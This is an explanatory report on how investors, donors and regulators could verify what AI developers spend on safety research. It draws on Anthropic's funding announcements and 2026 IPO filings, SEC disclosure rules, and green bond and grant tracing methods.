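# Verifying what AI developers spend on safety when money is raised for general corporate purposes

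## Money raised for general purposes and the claims made about it

Companies that develop advanced AI models get money from investors, lenders and customers. Much of what investors and lenders provide is for *general corporate purposes*, which means the company can spend it on any part of its business, including computing, salaries, products, acquisitions and safety research. Some developers nevertheless name safety among the things a particular round of financing will support. *Safety spending* here means spending on staff, computing and outside payments devoted to making AI systems safe, and anyone who gives a figure for it has to say which activities the figure includes.

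Such a statement is hard for an outsider to check because companies ordinarily put their money into one pool, where dollars from different sources can't be told apart.

### The common treasury

A company's common treasury is the cash and short-term investments that its managers can spend at their own discretion, however many bank accounts they keep it in. Money reaches it by several routes. Buyers of new shares pay cash and receive part-ownership. Buyers of bonds, and banks that make loans, pay cash and receive a promise of repayment with interest. Customers pay for the product. (When an existing shareholder sells old shares, the price goes to that shareholder and the treasury gets nothing, which is why the headline size of a share offering can exceed what the company collects.)

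Under double-entry bookkeeping, a company records each receipt twice, once as cash and once as its source, which may be equity, debt or revenue. It also records each payment twice, once as a reduction in cash and once as its use, such as a salary expense. The accounts therefore include every source and every use of money, but they do not show which source funded which use, because all the money is combined in a single figure for cash.

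Suppose a company holds $60 from shareholders and $40 that came later from customers, and it pays a safety researcher $10. The $10 came from shareholders if the oldest money is spent first, and from customers if the newest is. If every payment draws on the pool in proportion, $6 came from shareholders and $4 from customers. The bank statement is consistent with all three answers, so the company can publish whichever it prefers.

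Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, holds cash from both investors and customers, so its cash balance does not show how much of the investors' money remains unspent. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* puts that balance at $112.4 billion on 30 June 2026, equal to 80 percent of the $141.1 billion the company had raised since its founding. Financial Express (2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of that year and $3.92 billion of cash generated by operations.

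Arithmetic can sometimes narrow things down. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses ran at 251 percent of revenue in early 2025. Customers could not have covered a bill two and a half times the size of what they paid, so well over half of it must have fallen on investors, lenders or earlier savings. By the quarter to September 2026 the ratio had dropped to 58 percent, and the inference no longer works. For safety research it probably never works, at least at a company with substantial sales. A modest expense could have come entirely from shareholders, entirely from lenders or entirely from customers, and the totals would look the same. (Safety research also uses computing, so some unknown part of it already sits inside that 58 percent.)

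Other kinds of finance tie money to a specific use. In project finance, lenders fund a separate legal entity that owns one asset, such as a data centre or a power plant. They release money as construction proceeds and expect to be repaid from that asset's income. A donor makes a restricted grant for a named purpose, and the recipient accounts for it separately from its other funds. AI developers use some finance of a similar kind. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom that pay Anthropic's chip rent. An outsider can tell roughly what the money bought from the terms of those notes, but can't do the same with general corporate finance.

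### The announcement of September 2025

On 2 September 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion in a round led by the investment firm ICONIQ, at a valuation of $183 billion including the new money. In the final sentence of the announcement, the company said the money would add capacity to serve business customers, "deepen our safety research" and help it grow abroad. GIC, the Singaporean state investor, took part in the round and hosts its own copy of the release (Anthropic, 2025). The sentence about safety is identical in both versions, though a few other phrases differ. For example, GIC's copy describes Anthropic as the fastest-growing technology company in history, while Anthropic's page now has "one of the fastest-growing".

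That sentence doesn't give an amount or a share of the $13 billion, a date by which the deepening will happen, a starting level of spending, or a description of which research qualifies. It would be true whether Anthropic went on to spend an extra $1 million or an extra $5 billion on safety, and it could even hold with a flat budget if the same researchers did better work. The statement is therefore very unlikely to turn out false. That doesn't make it misleading, and nobody should expect a research budget in a press release about a share sale.

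Later rounds followed the same pattern on a larger scale. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced $65 billion of new funding, five times as much, which it expected to "advance our safety and interpretability research", expand computing and scale products and partnerships. (Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a model.) It again did not say how much would go to each use. The $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had committed earlier, so a round's total can combine new commitments with old ones. Anthropic (2026) received about $91.6 billion before costs from its November 2026 share offering. The stated use was general corporate purposes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026).

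In Anthropic's first years, outsiders could infer more about its spending from the stated purpose of a funding round. Financial Express reports that the company raised $124 million in May 2021 to develop AI systems that people could better understand and control, and $580 million in April 2022, when it had a team of about 40. It did not release Claude until March 2023. A small research company with no product to sell has few other things to spend money on, so its stated purpose is a fair guide to its spending, even if the money is pooled. Financial Express describes the 2022 money as "earmarked" for infrastructure to study powerful models. This report uses *earmark* more strictly, to mean a restriction that reserves a sum for a named use, which an announcement of intentions does not create by itself.

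### Three claims that sound alike

A reader who sees safety research in a list of uses may take away any of these:

- This money paid for safety research.
- The company spends a given amount on safety.
- The company spends more on safety because of this money.

These claims need different evidence, and proving one can leave the others unproven. An invented developer, the *example company*, helps to distinguish them. It has a yearly research and development budget of $10 billion and plans to spend $600 million of it, or 6 percent, on safety. Its equity plus debt is worth $1,000 billion. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real firm.

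Showing that this money paid for safety research requires *tracing*, which means linking a particular sum raised to particular expenditures through accounts, records or a separate legal entity. Suppose the example company sells new shares and puts $50 million of the proceeds into an account that pays only safety staff. To confirm the claim, a checker would want records of the deposit and the payments, the rule that limits withdrawals, and evidence that the recipients did safety work. The claim would then be about as well supported as financial claims get, but the checker would have learned nothing about the other $550 million in the plan.

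Establishing that the company spends $600 million a year on safety requires only evidence about the spending, whatever the source of the money: a definition of safety spending, a period, a list of the teams and subsidiaries included, payroll and computing records, and invoices from outside contractors. The evidence must also cover money already spent. The example company's $600 million is a plan, and the company may spend less than it planned, particularly when a product launch needs the same engineers and chips. Most of the difficulty lies in the definition, since a researcher who makes a model more reliable may be doing safety work and product work at the same time.

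The statement that the company spends more because of this money is a claim of *additionality*, meaning that the extra spending would not have occurred without the finance. It compares the actual budget with the one the company would have set without the money, which nobody can observe. The best substitutes are documents that predate the money, such as a budget the board approved before the round, or two versions of next year's plan, one assuming the round succeeds and the other assuming it fails. If the example company's board approves $600 million in January, the company sells shares in June, and the board raises the figure to $700 million in July, the increase is decent evidence of additionality but not proof. Sales may have beaten the forecast in the meantime, or a security incident may have frightened the directors into spending more regardless of the share sale.

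*Fungibility* makes additionality even harder to establish. Earmarked money can replace money the company would have spent on the same thing anyway, so total spending may not change even when every dollar is traced. The reverse case, in which money pays for safety work that would otherwise have been cut but can't be traced to it, gets less attention. A company short of cash might be about to dismiss half its safety team, then keep the team because it closes an unrestricted round. The round caused that spending, but no accountant could trace a dollar of it to anyone's salary.

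In September 2025, Anthropic said its new $13 billion would "deepen" its safety research, which suggests more research than there would otherwise have been. This is a claim of additionality, the kind for which outsiders have the least evidence. Anthropic also said in the release that its alignment work (research on getting models to act as their developers intend) and its interpretability work underpin "the performance and reliability of our models". If so, it had a commercial reason to pay for that research even without the new money. That is reassuring about total safety spending, but it makes the spending harder to attribute to the round.

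*Counterparty attribution* assigns safety spending to investors without tracing any money. It gives each financier a share of the whole company's activity, in proportion to the finance provided. The example company has $1,000 billion of finance, so each $1 billion carries a thousandth of the safety spending, or $600,000 a year. This is a convention for dividing up a known total, so an investor who reports that $600,000 has not shown that her money reached a safety team, or that the team would be smaller without her.

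### Who wants to know, and what they can see

Large private investors can learn the most, because they can bargain for information before they invest. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) describes how, by October 2026, Anthropic had told its backers that third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion, while its newly published prospectus showed the public a net loss for the first half of the year. An amended filing with nine-month results followed on 10 November. Large investors can also set conditions. Rijo notes that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. An investor with that much leverage could presumably also ask for a yearly figure for safety spending.

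Shareholders who buy on the stock exchange get the published accounts and a vote, but the vote may help them little in getting more information. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which opened its share offering, gives each ordinary share one vote but assigns 50.1 percent of the voting power on general matters to a company that the founders control. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally chooses the majority of the board. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concluded that public shareholders will have "zero voice" in how the company is run. This is slightly overstated, since they can embarrass the management with their votes, but a shareholder resolution demanding a safety budget would pass only if the founders supported it.

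Lenders mostly want to know whether they will be repaid. Loan contracts commonly require the borrower to send accounts and certify that it has stayed within agreed financial limits. A lender could also require a safety report, but it has little reason to do so unless it thinks a safety failure could threaten repayment.

Donors who fund safety research at universities and charities, by contrast, want to know what developers already pay for, and what they would pay for anyway, to avoid duplicating it. A donor can demand a report on its own grant, but the grant gives it no right to see a developer's books, even when that developer is the largest employer in the field the donor is trying to support.

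Regulators can compel companies to produce records only for purposes set by statute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission polices what companies tell investors. Its review of a share offering is not an endorsement, although it is easy to mistake for one. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement warns that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". A securities regulator may object if a company misleads investors about its safety spending, but its remit does not include judging whether $600 million is enough or whether it went on the right research.

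Everyone else relies on what the company publishes, either by choice or because the law requires it. A member of the public could ask Anthropic how much of the $13 billion announced in September 2025 would go to safety, but a private company generally has no duty to answer.

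## What prospectuses and accounts reveal about safety spending

Until November 2026 Anthropic was a private company, so US law did not require it to publish accounts, a research budget or a plan for the money it raised from large investors. A private company usually files a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Form D, which asks about the *use of proceeds* only where money goes to the company's own executives, directors or promoters. (Use of proceeds means what a company says it will do, or has done, with the money from a particular share sale, bond or loan.)

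Anything more is voluntary, and the wording varies from one round to the next. When Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, its stated uses included deeper research in interpretability and alignment, according to SVDaily's *Anthropic Valued at $61.5 Billion With $3.5 Billion in New Funding* (2025). In the release that GIC hosts for the February 2026 round, the stated uses were frontier research, product development and infrastructure, but not safety. In May 2026, safety research was listed first. No rule requires these statements to be consistent with each other or with a budget, so they don't show that safety spending fell in February and recovered in May.

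Outside estimates are a poor substitute for accounts. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, but the public could not read a version of it until 26 October. In the meantime PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, used computing data to estimate that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 44 percent in the second quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* later used the filing to calculate a margin of 85 percent for the first half of the year. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since also deducting partner fees and marketing would leave 66 percent. But if specialists can miss a headline figure by this much, outsiders' guesses at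 the safety budget deserve little trust.

### The statement before a sale

A company that offers securities to the US public must normally register them with the SEC and give buyers a prospectus. The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what such documents must contain. Item 504 of the regulation, as quoted in LegalFix's *(Item 504) Use of proceeds*, requires the company to state the principal purposes it intends to use the net proceeds for and the approximate amount for each. If it has "no current specific plan" for a significant portion of the money, it must say so and discuss its main reasons for the offering.

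Item 504 does not mention safety, so a prospectus has to list safety separately only if it is a principal purpose of the offering, which it rarely will be when the offering is very large. If the example company raised $100 billion and used the proceeds to cover one year of its planned safety spending, the $600 million would be 0.6 percent of the money raised. A lawyer could reasonably leave it off the list, even though it would be an enormous sum for the field.

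Most technology companies avoid specifying how they will spend the money by using the exception for companies without a specific plan. In typical wording from the law firm Cooley's model prospectus, *Use of Proceeds*, the company says that it can't specify all the uses with certainty, that it intends to use the money for general corporate purposes, and that its management will have "broad discretion" over it. Olshan, another law firm, observes that many issuers now give little detail, and suggests that some fear revealing their business plans to competitors.

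More detail is clearly feasible. Cooley notes that the SEC expects it from life sciences companies, many of which have little or no revenue and several clinical programmes to fund from the same cash. State regulators also ask for more detail. Under a model policy from NASAA (2022), the association of North American state and provincial securities regulators, the prospectus must contain a table showing the percentage and dollar amount for each purpose. The policy does not apply to the largest offerings, because Congress exempted shares listed on the major exchanges from state registration.

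A company that gives amounts can still reserve the right to change the uses under Item 504, provided that it discusses the specific contingencies that would cause a change and indicates the alternatives. For example, a developer that allotted $2 billion to safety research could add that it might spend the money on computing instead if revenue fell. Readers would still learn much more from that than from "general corporate purposes", which covers almost any spending.

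### Anthropic's share sale

The amount Anthropic expected to collect rose by about $20 billion in eight days. Observer reports that on 10 November 2026 the company estimated it would receive $84.6 billion after fees, assuming a share price in the middle of its $70 to $78 range. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, kept that range and offered 801 million new shares. The next day the company set the price at $83 and increased the new shares to 956 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). Existing shareholders sold another 24 million.

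Libnanews, a Lebanese news outlet, reports that the final prospectus put Anthropic's net proceeds at $104.8 billion. This includes a *private placement* of $26 billion, a sale of shares to chosen investors outside the public offering. Google and Nvidia each took $10 billion of it, and AMD took $2.5 billion. As in the May round, some of this money was not a new commitment, since part of Google's purchase fulfilled an earlier one. Subtracting the private placement leaves about $78.8 billion from the public sale. The banks could also buy a further 147 million shares, which would bring the combined total to about $117 billion. (Reports that the public offering raised $91.6 billion before costs evidently include those extra shares and leave out the private placement.)

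Libnanews lists Anthropic's stated uses for the money as current needs, operating expenses, investment in computing capacity and infrastructure, and recruitment. Anthropic might also make acquisitions, though it had no significant commitment to any. The only use it gave an amount for was taxes due on employees' share awards, at about $4.3 billion. Cooley says a technology company may need to list this kind of item separately. The remaining $100 billion or so could go to any part of the business.

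Safety research isn't in this list, although Anthropic had listed it first when it announced its private round in May. Libnanews paraphrases the prospectus, so the original may be worded differently, and a safety team's costs could fall under operating expenses, computing and recruitment. The omission therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic planned to spend less on safety, but it left buyers of the shares with no stated amount to compare with later spending.

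Anthropic gave a figure for another public-interest purpose. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the first public version of the filing included a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's economic effects. The rules would also have allowed Anthropic to give a figure for safety.

### The report after the sale

The SEC's Rule 463, which appears in LegalFix's *Report of offering of securities and use of proceeds therefrom*, requires a company that goes public to report how it used the money it raised. The company must do this in its first periodic report after the registration takes effect, and in each later one until it has accounted for all the proceeds. Anthropic's first such report will probably be its annual report for 2026, due in early 2027.

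Item 701(f) of Regulation S-K requires the company to report how much of the proceeds it has used for buildings, equipment, real estate, acquisitions, debt repayment, working capital and temporary investments. It must also specify any other purpose that has taken at least 5 percent of the proceeds or $100,000, whichever is less. In practice, safety need not appear separately in this report either, because a company can put salaries and cloud bills under working capital, which is already on the list. This is so even though the threshold for other purposes looks low enough to catch any serious safety programme.

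The report covers only money that the company has spent. In guidance on the rule, the SEC (2008) wrote that "merely earmarking funds for future use should not be reported." If Anthropic's managers set aside $2 billion for safety research in December 2026 and spent none of it by the end of the month, the annual report's account of proceeds should not include the $2 billion. The rule is sensible because investors could otherwise mistake plans for spending, but it also means that the report would reveal an internal safety fund to outsiders only after the money was spent, if at all.

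If a company uses the money it raised in a way that differs materially from what the prospectus described, it must briefly describe the change. A company that listed only general corporate purposes will rarely have a change to report.

Rule 463 applies only to a company's first registration statement, so Anthropic won't have to produce the same kind of report if it sells more shares in 2028. Item 701(f) also concerns registered securities, so it should not apply to the $26 billion private placement.

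Pooling the new money with existing cash makes the report less informative even about the money it covers. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering. The company could pay all of next year's bills from the old money, put the new money in government bonds, and truthfully report that it had made only temporary investments. Or it could do the same research and pay the same bills from the new money, and report that it had used the money for working capital.

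### The research and development line

A company's accounts cover all its spending, regardless of where the money came from. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense for each year, but not to break it down by subject. A company can therefore include a study of deceptive behaviour in models and a training run for a better coding assistant in the same total.

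Tom's Hardware identifies three main costs in Anthropic's filing, none of which is safety: serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. All three include computing, which is the largest expense. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts computing at $7.33 billion of the $12.65 billion in operating expenses for 2025. The table shows how Tom's Hardware breaks down the computing bill, including its own estimates for uses that the company did not report separately.

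| Computing and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The $5.93 billion is what remains of the 2026 total after subtracting the cost of serving customers and the highest plausible cost of free access. It must include some computing for safety research, alongside the training of new models and employees' use of Claude. The published figures are consistent with safety research receiving 1 percent of this amount, or about $59 million for the half-year, and also with it receiving 20 percent, or about $1.2 billion.

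The filing also describes Anthropic's computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If a company had a separate cluster of chips for safety research, a checker could read the supplier's invoice for it. When the same chips can answer customers' questions, train a model and run a safety experiment, the supplier charges for the capacity as a whole, and the only figure for each activity comes from how the company divides that bill. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Reassigning 5 percent of the first-half total from one heading to another would move almost $450 million without changing what any chip does.

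Safety work also falls under more than one heading. Filters that check customers' requests for dangerous content run while the model is serving customers, so their computing costs presumably belong in the $2.38 billion, and anyone who looked for safety spending only within research would miss them.

Companies give extra detail on costs that explain a change in their results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for donation matching. Investors needed to know why a profit had turned into a loss. A safety budget that grows in step with the rest of the company would not account for such a change, so companies would be most likely to discuss it if it suddenly rose or fell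 sharply.

They must also disclose large contractual commitments. Observer reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Outsiders can therefore see much of what the company will spend on computing. Most safety research creates no comparable obligation, because the company employs the researchers itself and can change how many it has or what they work on.

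In 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, issued Accounting Standards Update 2024-03. It requires public companies to break down their main expense lines by type of cost, such as employee pay and depreciation, for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026. Anthropic's first breakdown should therefore come with its 2027 accounts. It would show how much of the research line goes to pay, which would give a rough ceiling for the pay of safety researchers. It would not identify which employees do safety research, because the rule classifies costs by type, not purpose.

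### SpaceX and corporate bonds

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, also became an AI developer when it merged with xAI in February 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). It went public in June, raising $75 billion according to Observer and about $86 billion according to the Los Angeles Times. An option for the banks to buy 15 percent more shares, the same proportion as in Anthropic's offering, would account for the difference.

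The same disclosure rules apply to both companies, but safety spending is harder to find at SpaceX because its research costs can include rocket engines and satellites as well as AI models. Accounting rules require companies to report results for their main business segments, and this may separate AI from rockets. But a figure for the AI segment would still combine safety with everything else xAI does.

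A reported contract for Anthropic to buy $1.25 billion of computing a month from xAI surfaced in SpaceX's filing while Anthropic's own draft was still confidential, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), written for a marketplace in private company shares. Either party to a large contract may have to disclose it. Safety research done by a company's own staff has no second party, so other companies' filings are of little help in verifying what it spends on that work.

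Bonds usually come with even less information about how the company will use the money. Item 504 covers registered bonds as well as shares, but issuers can still cite general corporate purposes, as Meta did for the $30 billion of bonds it sold in October 2025. Bond buyers care mainly about repayment and have little reason to object. Because Meta registered its first securities long ago, Rule 463 does not require it to report on how it uses the proceeds. Meta would also be exempt from reporting on the equity sale of up to $95 billion that it was planning in autumn 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. On this point, buyers of Anthropic's first public shares are better off than Meta's investors.

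### Liability for misleading statements

Legal liability gives companies a reason to be accurate about safety spending, but also a reason to avoid the subject. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors and underwriting banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

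Suppose the example company writes in its prospectus that it spent $600 million on safety last year, when it spent $200 million. Buyers of its shares would still have to persuade a court that the false statement was material. The company's lawyers would argue that the $400 million difference is only 0.04 percent of the $1 trillion value of its equity plus debt. The buyers would answer that the company had presented safety as central to its business, and that customers and regulators might react badly to the truth. The buyers have the better argument if the company used the figure to sell its shares, though a court could go either way.

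Plans are harder to challenge than figures for past spending. If a company says it intends to spend $600 million and later spends $200 million, the statement was true when made if the managers meant it. Buyers would have a stronger case if the board had already approved a cut, because the company would have hidden a fact that contradicted its stated plan. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis.

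Warnings reduce the risk further. The Los Angeles Times quotes one from Anthropic's prospectus: "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", the company's term for developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the statutory protection for forward-looking statements, but courts can still take specific warnings into account. A general warning like this one makes it harder for an investor to claim that the company guaranteed success, but it doesn't disclose how much the company will spend on pursuing its purpose.

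Press releases about private rounds fall outside Section 11. Investors can sue over them under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which also applies to private sales, but they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss. Anthropic's 2025 statement that new money would "deepen" its safety research contains very little that investors could prove false.

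A developer that publishes a figure for safety spending takes on a legal risk that a silent competitor avoids. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission, one that does not make any other statement misleading, cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Section 11 does cover some omissions, but no current rule requires a separate safety figure. Publishing one may also worry investors who would prefer higher profits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. One would expect that from a document written to sell shares, whatever the company actually spends.

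These provisions also generally give claims only to people who bought or sold the developer's securities. A donor who funded the wrong research after relying on the developer's safety figure would not have a claim on that basis alone, and neither would someone harmed by an unsafe model. Investors who win usually receive compensation for their financial losses, but the company does not have to spend the missing $400 million on safety.

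## Tracing money to a specific use

A company can help outsiders trace its money by restricting a sum to a specific use before spending any of it. Borrowers have done this most with *green bonds*, whose issuers promise to spend the money only on projects that help the environment. Total issuance had passed $4 trillion by the end of 2025, according to *Taskforce on Official Standards and the Green Bond Principles* (2026), from the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body for the bond market. The method isn't specific to environmental projects, so an AI developer could issue a bond that pays only for safety research.

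### How a green bond works

Most green bond issuers follow a voluntary code, ICMA's *Green Bond Principles* (2025), which ICMA estimates is the reference for over 97 percent of these bonds. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) created a stricter label, "European Green Bond", which nearly 40 issuers have used. The label is optional, but issuers that use it must meet its conditions by law.

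Both follow much the same steps. The issuer first defines which spending is eligible. The Principles offer broad categories such as renewable energy and clean transport, and allow research and development as a supporting expense. The European regulation requires spending to fit the EU taxonomy, a detailed legal classification of environmentally sustainable activities, though up to 15 percent of the money can go to certain activities that don't meet its technical criteria. The issuer then selects projects, tracks the money, publishes a yearly *allocation report* showing where it went, and has an outsider review the arrangement.

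Under the Principles, the issuer should credit the proceeds to a sub-account, move them to a sub-portfolio or track them in some other appropriate way, and it can do this with "an amount equal to these net proceeds" rather than the proceeds themselves. An issuer can therefore put the bond money into its common treasury, spend the same amount on eligible projects, and record the match in a ledger. It should reduce the tracked balance as it allocates money and tell investors how it will invest the unallocated balance in the meantime.

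The European regulation is no stricter on this point. ICMA lists tracking through a sub-account among the recommendations that the European standard does not address. European issuers must show in their reports that they allocated the money to permitted uses, but they don't have to keep it in a separate account. Under either set of rules, an entry in the issuer's own records may be the only link between a bond and a wind farm.

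Both the Principles and the European Union also allow *refinancing*, which means using the bond to cover earlier spending or to replace the debt that paid for it. The Principles recommend that issuers estimate the share of the bond that will go to refinancing and say how far back the refinanced spending will go, but they set no limit. The European Union allows refinancing of operating costs, such as salaries, only if they date from the three years before the bond's issue, but sets no such limit for buildings and equipment.

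The two differ most on outside review. The Principles recommend, but do not require, an opinion before the sale on whether the bond's design follows the code, and a later check by an auditor or other third party on how the money was tracked and allocated. A European issuer must get a positive opinion before the sale from a reviewer registered with the EU's securities regulator, and another review once it has allocated all the money. It must publish each allocation report within 270 days of the end of the period the report covers, and the reviewer must have at least 90 of those days for the review. If the issuer matches its bonds to a whole portfolio of assets, a reviewer must check every report unless nothing in the portfolio has changed.

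An opinion from before the sale can only cover plans, so it is not evidence of how the issuer spent the money. In 2026, ICMA restructured its guidance on external reviews to distinguish more clearly between reviews before and after the sale. Even the compulsory European review after the sale assesses the allocation "on the basis of the information provided to the external reviewer". That review will be much more useful if the reviewer sees invoices and payroll entries rather than the issuer's own summary.

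### A $400 million safety bond

Suppose the example company sells a $400 million bond to pay for safety research. It can't use the European label, because the EU taxonomy covers only environmental activities, but it can copy the procedure. Banks and lawyers charge $2 million for the sale, which leaves $398 million to allocate.

Before the sale, the company publishes a list of eligible spending: the pay of three named research teams, the computing those teams use for experiments, and grants to outside researchers. Others might reasonably choose a different list. A committee of research managers and finance staff approves each project and records its reasons. The company puts the $398 million into a separate bank account, and the finance staff can withdraw money only for approved projects. Neither the Principles nor the European regulation would require that account.

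A year later the company publishes the first two columns of this table. The third column lists the records a reviewer would ask to see.

| Use of the money | Amount | Records behind the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay of safety staff | $150 million | Payroll entries for named employees, job descriptions, and timesheets for anyone who also did other work |
| Computing for safety experiments | $130 million | Usage logs tagged by project, suppliers' invoices, and the internal price per chip-hour |
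| Grants to outside research bodies | $40 million | Signed agreements, bank transfers, and confirmations from recipients |
| Refinancing of last year's safety costs | $30 million | Last year's payroll and invoices, and a register showing that no other bond or grant has already covered them |
| Not yet allocated | $48 million | A bank statement showing the cash and government bills held |
| Net proceeds | $398 million | The bond contract and the banks' statement of the sale and fees |

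The Principles also ask for a short description of each project and its expected impact, which for safety research would be much harder to supply than the amounts.

Spending on safety staff is fairly easy to check from inside the company. If they cost an average of $750,000 each, $150 million pays for 200 people, and a reviewer can count them, match them to the payroll and interview a sample about their work. The pay of people who split their time is harder to check. An engineer who spends half the year making a product more reliable has to divide her salary between safety and product work, and a timesheet she fills in from memory in December is poor evidence of what she did in March.

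The computing line depends on a price that the company chooses. If the safety teams used 52 million chip-hours, their computing would cost $130 million at $2.50 per chip-hour and $182 million at $3.50. Both prices could be defensible, because developers pay different rates for similar capacity. Rijo notes that Anthropic's amended filing describes computing under short-term commitments as costing "significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. A developer that buys both kinds could charge its safety teams the higher rate and its product teams the lower one, and report an extra $52 million of safety spending without running another experiment. Setting one pricing rule for all teams before the year starts would prevent this.

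The $30 million on the refinancing line moves from the restricted account to the common treasury to reimburse the company for wages and computing it paid for last year. The company can then spend it on anything, including chips for a new product. The line would still be accurate, and both the Principles and the European regulation accept refinancing. If the company had spent $500 million on safety in the year before the sale, it could have allocated the whole bond to those costs on the first day, published a correct report, and had $398 million to spend as it liked. The refinancing share is therefore the first figure to check in an allocation report.

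Refinancing is easier to review when the money paid for something that lasts. A reviewer can visit a wind farm ten years after the bond paid for it. The European regulation's portfolio method relies on this durability. It is open only to fixed and financial assets, and the issuer has to show that they are worth more than its outstanding European green bonds. A month of a researcher's time and a finished computing job leave no comparable asset, so a safety bond depends heavily on records the company makes as the work happens. Nobody can reliably sort computing jobs months later if they weren't tagged when they ran.

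None of the records in the table would show whether the research would have happened without the bond.

### No safety bond yet

As of November 2026, there appears to be no publicly known bond or loan whose terms reserve the money for AI safety research. The World Bank newsletter *Labeled Sustainable Bonds* (2026) reports that $7.52 trillion of labelled bonds had been issued by June 2026. It lists green, social, sustainability, sustainability-linked and transition bonds, and subcategories such as blue bonds and gender bonds, but no type for AI safety. The omission is weak evidence on its own because the newsletter concentrates on public borrowers in emerging markets. A private loan could also reserve money for safety research without outsiders knowing.

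The absence of safety bonds isn't surprising. Investors have bought very large amounts of developers' shares and bonds without such a restriction, and accepting one would give a developer less freedom and more paperwork. Lenders would also have little financial reason to prefer a safety bond. ICMA describes green project bonds, whose buyers are directly exposed to the risk of a particular project, and green revenue bonds, which the issuer repays only from a pledged stream of income. Safety research rarely earns income, so lenders would want repayment from the company as a whole, as with a standard green bond. They would then bear the same credit risk as buyers of the company's other bonds, and their only reason to choose the safety bond would be the promise about how the money is used.

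### Restricted grants

A grant usually gives the funder more control than a bond does. Suppose a foundation gives a university $10 million for interpretability research. The university opens a separate code for the grant in its ledger and charges salaries and equipment to it. When the grant ends, the university sends the foundation a statement of costs, and the agreement may require it to return any unspent money. The foundation can refuse to accept a cost that falls outside the agreed purpose. A bondholder who objects to a line in an allocation report may have no such right, because the Green Bond Principles do not create one and the bond contract may not either.

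US accounting rules for charities include a convention, which companies lack, for deciding whose money paid for an expense such as a salary. If a charity has both restricted and unrestricted money available for the same purpose, its spending on that purpose generally counts as using the restricted money first.

US federal grant rules bar agencies from requiring a separate bank account for a grant. The rules do require recipients to keep records of how they spent the award, including pay records that reflect the work people actually did. The money is separated in the recipient's ledger, as with most green bonds, but the government can audit the ledger and recover money spent improperly.

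A developer could accept a restricted grant for its own safety work, but more often it gives the money to another organization, and the recipient has the useful records.

### A separate legal entity

Suppose the example company sets up a subsidiary called Safety Research, gives it the $398 million and transfers the safety teams to it. The subsidiary has its own bank account, contracts and financial statements, and its rules permit only safety work. If it publishes audited statements, outsiders can see how much money came in, how much went out and roughly what it paid for. They no longer have to pick safety salaries out of the company-wide payroll.

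One remaining weakness is that the subsidiary, Safety Research, needs computing, and its parent is the obvious supplier. If Safety Research pays the parent $130 million to use its chips, the money returns to the parent's general funds, and the parent sets the price. The subsidiary's accounts would show $130 million of safety spending, but the parent may already have owned or rented the chips. A reviewer would need to compare the price with what an unrelated customer would pay, and confirm from the logs that the subsidiary used the chips for safety research.

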